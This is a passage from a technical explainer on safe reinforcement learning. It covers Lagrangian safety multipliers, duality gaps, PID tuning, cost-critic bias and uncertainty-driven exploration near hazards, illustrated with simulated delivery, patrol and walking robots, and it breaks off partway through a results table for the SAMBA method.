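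### Policies that no weights select

As the first section showed, no value of β makes the robot choose the gentle probe when λ is zero. If the three actions are plotted with task reward on the horizontal axis and information gain on the vertical axis, the line from driving on, at (1.00, 0), to the swerve, at (0.70, 0.69), passes just above the gentle probe, at (0.85, 0.30). This line is an edge of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all three points. A weighted sum always has its maximum at a corner of the hull, and for any positive β, at least one end of this line scores higher than the gentle probe because the probe lies below the line.

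Randomised policies partly make up for this. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between driving on and swerving earns the same average reward as the gentle probe and gains slightly more information. If only those two averages matter, the designer loses nothing. But the coin toss carries a 1-in-10 chance of a fall, compared with 1 in 50 for the gentle probe, and half of its deliveries earn only 0.70. When safety cost is added to the plot as a third dimension, the gentle probe becomes a corner of the convex hull, which is why it can be the optimal policy for a positive λ.

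Randomising can also be hard to defend to customers or regulators. Szepesvári notes that it raises questions of accountability and explanation, for instance in autonomous driving. But forbidding it makes the problem much harder to solve. Even deciding whether a policy without randomness can meet a set of limits is NP-hard, which means that no known method handles every large case efficiently. The proof uses the classic problem of deciding whether a route through a network can visit every point once and return to the start. Limits on the discounted number of visits to the starting point can force a policy to trace such a route, so a fast test for the limits would also solve that problem quickly.

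If the agent can randomise, the duality gap is zero under mild conditions. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove this for bounded rewards, provided that some policy meets the limits with room to spare. The result is not obvious, because returns depend on a policy's action probabilities in a complicated, non-convex way. The proof avoids this by describing each policy by its occupation measure, which records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted:

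1. Return and cost are both weighted averages over the occupation measure, so they change in proportion when the measure does.
2. The average of two policies' occupation measures is itself the occupation measure of some policy.
3. That policy's return and cost lie halfway between those of the other two. The best score at a limit halfway between two others is therefore at least the average of their best scores.
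4. A graph of the best score against the limit therefore has no dents. At any limit that leaves room to spare, a straight line can touch the graph from above, and the slope of that line is λ.

A limit of zero falls leaves no room to spare, because no policy has a negative cost, so the theorem does not cover it.

Neural networks can represent policies only approximately, which opens a small gap. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total error of ε in every state, the loss is at most

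(largest reward + λ · largest cost) · ε / (1 − γ)

where λ is the price of a slightly tighter limit. With rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, γ = 0.99, λ = 4/3 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2.3, against a highest possible return of 100. Paternain and colleagues caution that many networks in use don't have this accuracy, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. If the delivery robot drew the strength of its swerve from a bell curve, for example, it couldn't choose "gentle" five times in six and "hard" once in six without also choosing many strengths in between.

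The researchers tested the theorem on a small grid where the shortest route to a goal crosses an unsafe bridge and a longer route crosses a safe one. The limit required the agent to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When the researchers computed the exact best route for each λ, the gap effectively vanished. When they took a single learning step instead, the gap shrank more slowly. In both cases the agent learned to take the safe bridge. With the coarsest representation of the grid, it failed to learn a successful policy.

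The zero-gap result can also fail when the agent has to guard against a range of possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere between two values. The gap is positive when the two values differ and zero when they are equal. This is probably because the second step of the proof fails. The policy that reproduces an average of two others depends on the transition probabilities, so a policy that works for one possible environment may not work for another. This matters for information-seeking agents, which don't yet know their environment.

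### A problem with no right weights

A zero gap guarantees that the best λ gives the right score, but the best policy for that λ may still fail to solve the constrained problem. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a robot that patrols three rooms. From the central room it must go to one of two side rooms. From a side room it can stay or return to the centre. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each side room and otherwise as much time as possible in the centre. (A minimum on time inside a room is the same as a limit on time outside it.) The solution is to choose each of the two available moves with equal probability in every room, so that the robot spends a third of its time in each.

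Suppose a step in the centre is worth 1, and steps in the side rooms are worth λ₁ and λ₂. If both weights are below 1, the best policy spends half its time in the centre, which leaves too little for the side rooms. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the best policy stays in the first side room forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy is equally good, so the weights can't be used to choose between them.

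Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by making the weights part of the state. They train one policy that takes the current weights as an input, and they keep updating the weights after training ends. A weight rises while the robot is behind its target for that room and falls while it is ahead, so the weights record past shortfalls. The robot stays in one side room until the weights change, then moves on. Its long-run average behaviour meets all the targets, although no single stretch does.

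The same idea gives the delivery robot the right mixture of actions without a coin toss. Suppose the robot faces a newly loosened wheel every morning, and each day λ changes in proportion to the chosen action's fall probability minus 0.05. A gentle probe lowers λ by 0.03 times the step size, and a swerve raises it by 0.15 times the step size, so five gentle probes cancel the effect of one swerve on λ. Whenever λ drops below 4/3, the robot swerves once and then makes five gentle probes.

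This method provably meets the limits in the long run with probability one, and its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size. In simulations, a robot had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, which is a weakness for safety. The robot can violate a limit for a while and make up for it later, which is acceptable for patrol times but not for injuries.

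### Fixed penalties in practice

The theory suggests that a small change in a fixed penalty can cause a large change in behaviour, and experiments support this. Achiam trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but incurred a cost whenever it left a narrow strip down the middle. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot pursued the reward and incurred very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 it avoided the cost and never learned to earn any reward. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in obstacle avoidance, where low penalties lead to reckless movement and high ones discourage exploration. Its method avoids the need to choose a penalty by learning which actions are unsafe in each state and replacing any unsafe action with the nearest acceptable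 one.

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports a more systematic test. It uses SafeLife, a grid-based game in which an agent builds or removes patterns of living cells and can damage other patterns by accident. The researchers trained agents with many different penalties λ on these side effects, and scored them by

75 · reward + 25 · (1 − length/1000) − 200 · side effects

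where length is the number of steps taken. An agent that does nothing scores zero.

| Task | Result as λ rises |
|---|---|
| Removing patterns | Little change until λ reaches about 0.35, then reward drops quickly and side effects soon fall to nearly zero |
| Creating patterns | Moderately high reward or low side effects, but never both, and every agent scores below zero |
| Navigating to an exit | Side effects shrink but remain substantial at every λ |

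In the removal task, no intermediate value of λ gave both high reward and few side effects. Side effects fell only after reward had dropped, and values of λ in the transition did poorly on both.

The poor results at intermediate values of λ point to a failure of learning rather than a non-convex trade-off between reward and side effects. If training found the best policy for each λ, raising λ could never increase side effects, and it could never reduce reward without also reducing side effects. An agent that has to get past fragile patterns may incur so many penalties early on that it stops trying before it learns to remove patterns safely. A method that adjusts λ to meet a limit could have the same problem when λ passes through those values.

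The choice of weight mattered even less in the navigation task. Agents had to cross either a region of fragile green patterns or one of robust yellow patterns that repair themselves, and none reliably learned to prefer the yellow region at any penalty. Replacing the penalty with a limit wouldn't by itself teach an agent to tell the two kinds of pattern apart.

### Whether safety belongs in the reward

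Ray and colleagues argue that researchers should adopt constraints as the standard way to describe safety, because engineers generally make a system safe by keeping it away from hazards, which is a constraint on its behaviour. A designer who uses a penalty cannot work out before training which λ will produce the required level of safety. A fixed penalty also does nothing to keep the agent safe while it is learning. Many kinds of harm have a level below which further reductions no longer matter. A limit expresses this threshold directly, unlike a weighted sum.

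They also conjecture that separate safety costs will carry over better from one task to another. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for the next, but a cost for hitting a person applies whatever the robot is building.

Critics object that constraints only move the problem, because a designer can make mistakes in a cost function as easily as in a reward function. Ray and colleagues reply that researchers can learn cost functions from human judgements, just as they learn reward functions. Constraints are therefore compatible with learning from human judgements, but if the cost function leaves out a hazard, the agent will still ignore it, whether λ is fixed or adjusted.

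Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. If that is true, a separate safety limit should be unnecessary. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* aims to specify what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold, rather than to confirm or refute it. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is "limiting" for problems with constraints, since in general no single reward on the same states and actions can replace the constraints. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley take a similar position. They favour keeping several objectives separate and argue against *Reward is Enough*, a paper by Sutton and others that explains intelligence as reward maximisation. Ray and colleagues, however, cite the reward hypothesis in support of constraints, reasoning that if reward functions can describe every goal, cost functions can describe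 a vast range of limits.

In the three-action example, a limit of 0.05 rules out always swerving. The gentle probe scores 1.15, and the mixture of swerving and the gentle probe scores 1.19, so the mixture ranks above both of its parts. No fixed reward can produce this ranking, because the expected reward of a mixture always lies between the expected rewards of its parts.

A defender of a single reward could answer that the ranking is unreasonable. If every fall does the same damage, the owner's real objective has a fixed λ, and the limit is only a substitute for a λ that the owner finds hard to state. Ray and colleagues also rank every agent that exceeds the limit below every agent that meets it, so a useful robot with a cost of 0.051 would rank below one that never leaves its charging station. This answer is weaker when the limit comes from outside. If a regulator will withdraw the robot's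 licence above five falls per hundred deliveries, the owner does face an abrupt loss at the limit.

The disagreement affects how designers state their aims more than it affects the algorithms. The patrol robot maximises a single weighted reward at every moment, although the weights depend on its past behaviour. Szepesvári likewise observes that methods for constrained problems can use a single-reward method as a component, with a second procedure adjusting the weights. He sees this as a reason to prioritise the single-reward problem, though he doubts that a single reward can express every goal.

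## How the safety multiplier behaves in training

A common way to find the right safety multiplier λ, the price of a limit, is to adjust it by trial and error during training. After each round, the algorithm estimates the policy's safety cost C, compares it with the limit d and updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (C − d))

where η is a step size. This rule is called dual ascent. The multiplier rises in proportion to any cost above the limit, falls when the cost is below it, and stops at zero because a negative λ would reward the agent for doing harm. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the manual for an open-source library, warns that results are sensitive to η and to the starting value of λ. If either is large, the agent may earn little reward, and otherwise it may exceed the limit.

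PPO-Lagrangian combines this rule with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy a little at a time. PPO makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that it led to more reward than the policy's average in that state. PPO-Lagrangian trains a second network, the cost critic, to predict safety cost, and uses it to calculate a cost advantage in the same way. The policy then learns from

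(reward advantage − λ · cost advantage) / (1 + λ)

The division keeps a large λ from causing huge changes to the policy. In the example code in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the cost limit is 25 per episode, λ starts at 0.001 and η is 0.035. By the formula above, a cost of 50 would raise λ to 0.876 in one update, giving safety cost 47% of the weight and reward 53%. An information bonus would normally be added to the reward, so a rise in λ reduces the influence of both task reward and information.

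### A limit that holds only on average

The delivery robot in the previous section followed this rule when it alternated one swerve with five gentle probes. With β = 1, a limit of 0.05 falls per delivery and a step size of 1, the swerve raises λ from 1.33 to 1.48, and the five gentle probes bring it back to 1.33.

The cost averages exactly 0.05 over the cycle, which is the limit, but no single policy in the cycle has that cost. One delivery in six carries a 20% chance of a fall, and the other five use less than half of the limit. An engineer who stops training at an arbitrary moment and keeps the latest policy has a one-in-six chance of deploying a robot that always swerves. The patrol robot avoided this problem because it kept updating its weights after training, but most agents stop updating theirs when training ends.

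The average comes out right because λ keeps a running account of the excess cost. Adding up all the updates gives

total cost above the limit ≤ (final λ − initial λ) / η

If λ stays within some range, the average excess per update must shrink towards zero as training goes on, regardless of the individual policies. The formula also shows how many extra falls to expect from starting with no penalty. From λ = 0, the robot swerves nine times before its first gentle probe, with 1.8 expected falls compared with the 0.45 allowed by the limit. With a step size of 0.1, it swerves 89 times before that probe.

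The theory nevertheless calls for a small step size. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that convergence proofs have relied on changing λ more slowly than the policy, so the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

### Accumulated error and PID control

Stooke and colleagues compare dual ascent to integral control, an engineering method that sets a control according to the sum of past errors. This sum grows as long as the cost is above the limit, so the multiplier peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The strong penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit. In one of their tests, with a simulated four-legged robot, the cost and the multiplier rose and fell this way throughout training.

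The delivery robot does the same if it changes its policy gradually. Let q be the probability that it swerves instead of probing gently. Swerving adds 0.24 to the score and 0.18 to the cost, so gradient learning gives

rate of change of q = 0.24 − 0.18λ

rate of change of λ = η · (0.18q − 0.03)

These equations describe a pendulum without friction. For small swings, q and λ circle the correct values, 1/6 and 4/3, and never settle there.

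Late measurements make the swings larger. If the cost estimates in the original step-by-step example arrive three updates late, the robot swerves four times in a row and then makes twenty gentle probes, while λ climbs as high as 1.84, but the average cost is still 0.05. Noise also keeps λ moving. If the algorithm estimates the cost from batches of 20 deliveries, a policy with exactly the permitted risk will have no falls in 36% of batches and at least two in 26%, so λ will change after about six batches in ten even though the policy is right.

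The remedy that Stooke and colleagues proposed in 2020 was PID control, which adds two terms to the sum:

λ = max(0, K_P · (C − d) + K_I · sum of past excess + K_D · latest rise in cost)

The proportional term, with strength K_P, responds to the current excess and acts as friction in the pendulum equations, so q settles at 1/6. The derivative term, with strength K_D, responds when the cost is rising, even if it is still below the limit. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives dual ascent with step size K_I. The friction helps only if the policy can change gradually. A robot that always takes the highest-scoring action will keep alternating between the two probes, because no value of λ makes it mix them.

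In tests on Safety Gym, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept returns high over a wide range of K_I. The derivative term prevented the cost from overshooting the limit. Raising K_I alone also stopped the oscillation, but returns fell because λ jumped between extremes. The delivery robot has the same problem with a step size of 50. One swerve raises λ from 1.33 to 8.83, which is above 7.5, the point at which the robot stops probing altogether.

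Stooke and colleagues also made the method less sensitive to the scale of the rewards by rescaling the cost's effect on the policy to match the reward's. Training then changed little when they multiplied or divided the rewards by ten.

Later comparisons are less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes giving the policy its remaining safety budget as an input, found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, the average cost was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 with the ordinary multiplier. But the highest-cost 1% of episodes reached at least 83 with PID control, compared with 64 with the ordinary multiplier.

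*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,480 training runs on eight tasks, some with λ fixed at one of 25 values and others with λ updated automatically. The best λ varied with the task and the cost limit, and no update method was consistently best. On one navigation task, no method met a cost limit of 25. The researchers tested only one PID setting, without the derivative term, so better tuning might have helped. They conclude that PID control moves the stability problem into the choice of its settings instead of solving it.

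Dual ascent, which updates λ automatically, matched the best fixed λ on two of four navigation tasks and did better on the other two. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the different course that learning takes. One likely reason is that λ starts near zero, so the agent can learn the task before the penalty becomes strong enough to discourage it. This requires tolerating unsafe behaviour early in training. The researchers also found large differences between runs, and ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

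Control engineering also offers more elaborate rules. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a controller that estimates disturbances and cancels them. They report up to 74% fewer violations, but this best-case figure is a poor guide to the typical gain.

### Cost critics that guess too low

A well-behaved multiplier doesn't help much if the cost critic's estimates for dangerous actions are too low. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) traces many violations to this underestimation. It arises because the agent looks for the action with the lowest estimated cost, and that action is often one whose estimate happens to be too low.

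Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 0.05, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.02 too high or too low. The lower of the two estimates is 0.03 three times out of four and 0.07 otherwise, so it averages 0.04, which is 0.01 too low. The critic's estimate for one state builds on its estimate for the next, so the error can recur at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can add up to about 1.

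Gao and colleagues compared critics' cost estimates with the average cost of 1,000 episodes and found that the critics persistently underestimated it, including in agents with PID control. Raising λ is an imperfect fix because it magnifies the critic's errors along with its accurate estimates.

Their method, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), adds an extra cost near places where the agent has already got into trouble. It stores a compressed description of each recent state that incurred a safety cost and compares the current state with the ten most similar ones:

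similarity = 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001)

The extra cost is the square root of the sum of the ten similarities. Before normalisation, it is 3.16 if the current state matches all ten states, 0.95 at a distance of 0.1 from each and 0.10 at a distance of 1. This reverses the visit-count bonus by penalising the agent for returning to known danger instead of rewarding it for novelty. The extra cost is also multiplied by a weight that rises when the critic's estimates are too low and falls when they are too high. This weight shrinks over time so that the critic can converge to the true cost.

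On eight simulated tasks with six runs each, MICE had fewer violations than the methods it was compared with, and its returns were similar or better. In the four tasks with a speed limit, its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. Adding a constant to the cost worked less well. A constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, which suggests that the extra cost has to be added in the right places. The memory contains only harm that has already happened, though, so it can't help the agent avoid a new kind of accident.

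### Penalties that start before the limit

Dual ascent can let λ fall to zero while the cost is below the limit, and the objective then doesn't penalize the agent as its cost rises toward the limit. Two methods from 2025 replace the multiplier with a fixed curve that gets steeper near the limit.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, use a logarithmic barrier. Their method (PCPO) charges the agent as if

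λ = 1 / (τ · (d − C))

where τ is a constant and d − C is the unused part of the limit. Very close to the limit and beyond it, λ stays at τ. If the delivery robot can adjust its swerve probability gradually and τ is 100, it settles on swerving one time in eight. Its cost is then 0.0425 and its score 1.18, compared with 0.05 and 1.19 for the best policy. The robot gives up 0.01 of its score for a policy that stays put and meets the limit by itself.

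PCPO also gives an intrinsic reward near the cost limit for behaviour that is informative about the constraint and reduces cost. In the tests below, a simulated robot had to walk without going too fast, and the limit was half the cost of an agent trained without a limit. The comparison method adjusts a multiplier by dual ascent. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals from six runs.

| Robot | Cost limit | Cost, dual ascent | Cost, PCPO | Return, dual ascent | Return, PCPO |
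|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 260 ± 40 | 240 ± 3 | 1,307 | 1,342 |
| Walker2d | 333 | 296 ± 61 | 313 ± 18 | 2,786 | 3,573 |
| Ant | 465 | 467 ± 110 | 448 ± 9 | 3,444 | 3,752 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 515 ± 294 | 432 ± 16 | 3,303 | 3,747 |

The narrower range of costs matters at least as much as the lower average, because a designer usually deploys a single trained robot. With dual ascent, the average cost for HalfCheetah is a poor predictor of the cost of any one run.

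A barrier can also make an agent too cautious. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond. Too large an incentive to avoid the water leads it to stay away from the rock as well. In their method, Incrementally Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (IP3O), the effective multiplier is a constant κ beyond the limit and

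κ · exp(−(d − C)/α)

below it. The second constant, α, sets how quickly the incentive fades as the agent moves further inside the limit. With κ = 2 and α = 0.01, the delivery robot would swerve about one time in seven. With κ = 1 it would always swerve, because the penalty would never reach the necessary price of 4/3. The guarantee for IP3O likewise requires κ to be at least as large as the right λ, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

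Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep a multiplier but calculate it afresh from each batch of episodes. They observe that if the policy is held fixed, the exact solution for λ jumps from zero to its maximum as the cost crosses the limit. Their replacement is a smooth response:

λ = b · (average cost + weighted cost − d)

with λ kept between 0 and a maximum. The weighted cost is an average that gives each episode a weight of exp((R − λC)/τ), where R and C are the episode's reward and cost. It therefore depends mostly on the episodes with the highest reward after the penalty, which are the ones that training is likely to make more common. If those episodes are unusually costly, λ rises early.

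When every episode has the same cost, the penalty begins once that cost passes half the limit. With b = 0.1 and a limit of 25, λ rises from zero at a cost of 12.5 to 1.5 at 20 and 2.5 at 25. The weighted cost depends on λ, so the algorithm solves for λ with a short numerical search.

The table compares the method with PPO-Lagrangian on two walking robots with a cost limit of 25. The overshoot is how far the cost exceeds the limit, averaged over all updates, with updates within the limit counted as zero.

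| Robot | Method | Updates above the limit | Average overshoot | Average change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | PPO-Lagrangian | 38.7% | 3.25 | 0.0075 |
| Ant | Structural dual adaptation | 6.7% | 0.18 | 0.0865 |
| Walker2d | PPO-Lagrangian | 41.7% | 4.90 | 0.0115 |
| Walker2d | Structural dual adaptation | 13.0% | 1.41 | 0.1154 |

The safety multiplier λ moved about ten times as much per update with the new method, but the safety cost was steadier. A smooth plot of λ is therefore poor evidence that an agent is safe. The two methods' final returns on Ant were almost equal, at 3,200 and 3,206.

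Part of the improvement could have come from penalising the agent early. Yu and colleagues tested this with a version that always began penalising the agent at half the limit and ignored how the average cost was changing. This version exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates on Ant and 74.1% on a swimming robot, compared with 6.7% and 27.1% for the full method.

They also tested the method on 18 settings of HASARD, a set of tasks in which the agent sees through a first-person camera. It was the only method whose average cost met the limit in every setting. Its cost was sometimes far below the limit. In one setting it was 12.8 against a limit of 50, though the reward there was more than twice that of PID control. Some caution may remain because, in theory, the method reaches the exact optimum only if the designer chooses b using the right λ, which is the value the designer originally needed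 to find.

### Tuning both weights at once

A designer could treat information in the same way as safety, by asking for a minimum amount and letting the information weight β adjust:

β ← max(0, β + η · (minimum information − I))

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (C − d))

Suppose the designer requires the delivery robot to gain at least 0.5 nats of information per delivery at a safety cost of at most 0.05. No policy can meet both requirements. The most informative policy within the cost limit swerves one time in six and otherwise probes gently, which yields only 0.30 + 0.39/6 = 0.365 nats.

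The update rules cannot detect this. While information is below the requirement, β rises and makes the robot swerve more. The extra falls raise λ, which makes it swerve less, and information drops below the requirement again. With a step size of 1, β eventually grows by about 0.024 per update and λ by about 0.051, and neither stops growing. The robot swerves 45% of the time, which yields 0.476 nats of information at a safety cost of 0.101. It nearly meets the information requirement but falls twice as often as permitted.

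That compromise results from the arbitrary choice of units and step sizes. Making the step size for λ ten times as large reduces the cost to about 0.070, which is still too high. Task reward also loses its influence. After 1,000 updates, β is about 25 and λ is about 53, so a prompt delivery counts less than a fiftieth as much as a fall.

A designer can notice the problem by plotting both multipliers. They usually move around fixed levels when both requirements can be met, but here they climb steadily together while neither requirement is met. To confirm this, the designer can switch off task reward and train the robot only to maximise information within the cost limit. If it never gets above 0.365 nats, the target of 0.5 is impossible.

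Capping λ can hide the warning and also determines which requirement the robot fails to meet. With λ capped at 10, β settles near 5 and the robot gets its 0.5 nats by swerving about half the time, at a cost of 0.11. Both multipliers look stable, but the robot falls more than twice as often as permitted. If the designer caps β at 1 instead, λ settles near 4/3 and the cost averages 0.05, but the robot gains less than the required 0.5 nats.

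A minimum information gain can also become impossible to meet during training. If the same wheel stays loose, one swerve identifies it and leaves nothing more to learn about it, so a fixed requirement of 0.5 nats would keep raising β indefinitely. The tuning rule in *MaxInfoRL* avoids this by comparing the policy with a delayed copy of itself instead of with a fixed minimum.

That rule can still work against the safety multiplier. Suppose a swerve raises λ by 0.15 and the robot switches to the gentle probe. The robot's information gain drops from 0.69 to 0.30 nats while the delayed copy still swerves, so with a step size of 1 the rule raises β by 0.39. This adds 0.15 to the swerve's score relative to the gentle probe, more than the 0.03 that the rise in λ had subtracted, so the robot goes back to swerving. To avoid this, β would need a step size smaller than about a fifth of λ's.

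*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) combines a bonus for varied actions with a safety multiplier and a second penalty coefficient that can never decrease. The second coefficient prevents a cycle in which the penalty repeatedly relaxes. But if the requirements conflict, it also keeps the agent from recovering after the designer corrects them. The designer would then have to reset the multipliers as well as change the targets.

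## When the information reward points towards danger

A delivery robot that keeps away from a loading ramp collects thousands of readings of the warehouse floor and hardly any of the ramp. By the earlier formula for noisy readings, another reading yields about 0.0005 nats on a floor with 1,000 readings and 0.14 nats on a ramp with three, nearly 300 times as much. More trips across the floor reduce only the floor's figure, so the longer the robot avoids the ramp, the more strongly its information reward favours going there.

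Cowen-Rivers, Moens and colleagues (2020), in *SAMBA*, describe this conflict and show it in simulation. They trained one model of a pendulum on 100 samples and another of a cart-mounted double pendulum on 500, then mapped each model's entropy across the possible states. Entropy was highest mostly in the regions they had marked as unsafe. *Bounded Exploration with World Model Uncertainty in Soft Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024) warns that a novelty-seeking robot may walk into hazards, and proposes that agents pursue uncertainty only among actions that look good for the task.

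### The sign of the weight on uncertainty

Suppose an action earns task reward r and has an estimated safety cost c, and let σ be the standard deviation of the agent's uncertainty about it. An exploration bonus adds βσ, with β here in units of reward per unit of σ instead of per nat. A cautious designer also judges the cost pessimistically, as c + κσ, where κ is the number of standard deviations of bad luck to allow for. The score is then

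r + βσ − λ(c + κσ) = r − λc + (β − λκ)σ

The bonus and the pessimism combine into one term. The agent seeks uncertainty if β is greater than λκ and avoids it if β is smaller. If the two are equal, the agent ignores its uncertainty and behaves as if the designer had added neither the bonus nor the pessimism.

Suppose the ramp and a familiar corridor offer the same task reward and the same estimated risk of a fall, but the ramp's estimate has a σ of 0.1. With β = 3 and λ = 2, the ramp scores 0.1 higher than the corridor if κ is 1 and 0.1 lower if κ is 2. The robot would therefore be either curious or careful about the ramp, even if its designer wanted both.

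Researchers have used uncertainty as both a bonus and a penalty. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) applies the same measure of epistemic uncertainty to online exploration, where the agent should seek uncertainty, and to learning from a fixed data set, where the agent should avoid it. In *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, Radic Webster and Flach (2021) penalised plans whose predicted outcomes varied across an ensemble. Their agent stayed in familiar areas without an explicit safety limit, but it earned less reward.

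The sign of the weight on uncertainty can also change during training if the algorithm adjusts λ. Dual ascent usually starts λ near zero, so the weight starts near +β, when the agent knows least. With β = 3 and κ = 2, its sign changes at λ = 1.5. If the agent stays within the cost limit for a long time, λ may fall below that value, and the agent will seek out the uncertain places it had been avoiding. To prevent this, the designer has to lower β along with λ.

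### When one σ is not enough

The derivation assumes that the bonus and the penalty use the same σ. On a foam mat with nothing nearby to hit, the robot may be unable to predict how its wheels will slip but can be sure that no harm will follow. In front of a glass door, it may predict its own movement exactly without knowing whether the door would break. If the agent estimates the two uncertainties separately, the combined term becomes

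β · σ(dynamics) − λκ · σ(cost)

and the robot can be curious about the mat and careful with the door. The ramp is still a problem, because the same missing data leaves the robot unsure of both its movement and its risk.

Randomness in the environment needs its own treatment as well. Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2024), in *A unified uncertainty-aware exploration*, argue that adding it to epistemic uncertainty leads to excessive risk-taking. Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, give a planner three separate terms:

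- a bonus for epistemic uncertainty, measured by the disagreement of an ensemble
- a penalty for predicted randomness
- a large penalty at each step where the predicted probability of entering a forbidden region exceeds a threshold

The last term counts both kinds of uncertainty, since a fall does the same damage whether noise or ignorance caused it. One of Vlastelica and colleagues' test environments has three bridges over lava. The longest has walls. The second is shorter and has no walls, so it is dangerous mainly for an unskilled agent. The shortest is exposed to random gusts of wind. Practice can make the second bridge safe, but it can't stop the wind, so a planner that used only total uncertainty could not identify which bridge was worth practising on. They conclude from their experiments that separating the two kinds of uncertainty is essential for good performance.

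The simple formula also fails when the bonus is information gain in nats, because information gain isn't proportional to σ. With measurement noise of variance 1, the uncertainty terms become

β · ½ ln(1 + σ²) − λκσ

With β = 1 and λκ = 0.3, the sum is positive only when σ is between about 0.76 and 6.0, and it peaks at σ = 3. The agent therefore prefers moderate uncertainty and avoids low or very high uncertainty. If λκ is above about 0.40, the sum is never positive and the agent avoids all uncertainty.

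### SAMBA

SAMBA, the method of Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, has all three parts of the general objective. It solves

maximise w · R(π) + (1 − w) · Z(π), subject to CVaR(C) ≤ d

where Z is an exploration score, w sets the balance, and CVaR is the average cost over the worst outcomes. (The original minimises a task cost, which is the same with the sign reversed.) The method doesn't need a safe policy to start from. A random policy collects the first data in the real environment, and a Gaussian process learns the dynamics from it. The algorithm then improves the policy on simulated trajectories from that model, collects more real data with the new policy, and repeats.

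The exploration score measures how much a prediction depends on individual data points. For a possible state and action x, it is

Z(x) = average over i of KL(prediction at x without point i ‖ prediction at x with all points)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, here in nats. In a constructed example, an agent has taken 11 readings across three places, which are too far apart for a reading at one to give information about the others. The prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and every reading matched the model's prediction.

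| Readings at the place | Model variance | Information gain from another reading (nats) | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

Information gain is highest where the agent has never been, but the leave-one-out score is zero there, because removing a reading can't change a prediction that no reading affects. The score is also low where readings are plentiful, because removing one of ten barely changes the prediction, so it is highest in places with a little data. It also falls with distance, from 0.07 at a spot whose value has a correlation of 0.9 with the place that has one reading to 0.002 at a correlation of 0.5.

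But the score doesn't depend on whether the nearby data came from a safe place. A single reading from inside a hazard would attract the agent as much as one from anywhere else. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues therefore assume that safe data outnumber unsafe data. They acknowledge that this is not true in general and rely on the CVaR limit to make it true. The assumption is weakest at the start, when the data come from a random policy and the limit applies to simulations from a poor model.

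To set w, the algorithm computes two gradients, which are the directions of policy change that raise task reward and exploration fastest. It then picks the w between 0 and 1 that makes the combined vector

w · (task gradient) + (1 − w) · (exploration gradient)

as short as possible. A small step in this direction raises both quantities, unless no direction can. If the task gradient is (3, 0) and the exploration gradient is (0, 1), then w is 0.1 and the combined vector is (0.3, 0.9). A small step along it raises both quantities at the same rate. The safety limit has its own multiplier, and its gradient comes on top, so the full step may still lower either one.

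This rule removes the need to choose β but has side effects. In this example, multiplying the task reward by ten cuts w to about 0.001 and turns the policy further towards exploration, whereas with a fixed β it would turn the policy away from it. If the exploration gradient shrinks to zero, the rule gives exploration all the weight and task performance stops improving.

Cowen-Rivers and colleagues tested SAMBA on a pendulum, a double pendulum on a cart and a robot arm that reaches for a target, each with an unsafe region. The table compares SAMBA with the same Gaussian-process method without the exploration term, and with a version of PPO that has a safety constraint but no model. The last column shows averages over three runs.

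| Task | Method | Real samples | Safety cost in training | Unsafe steps per 10,000 after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
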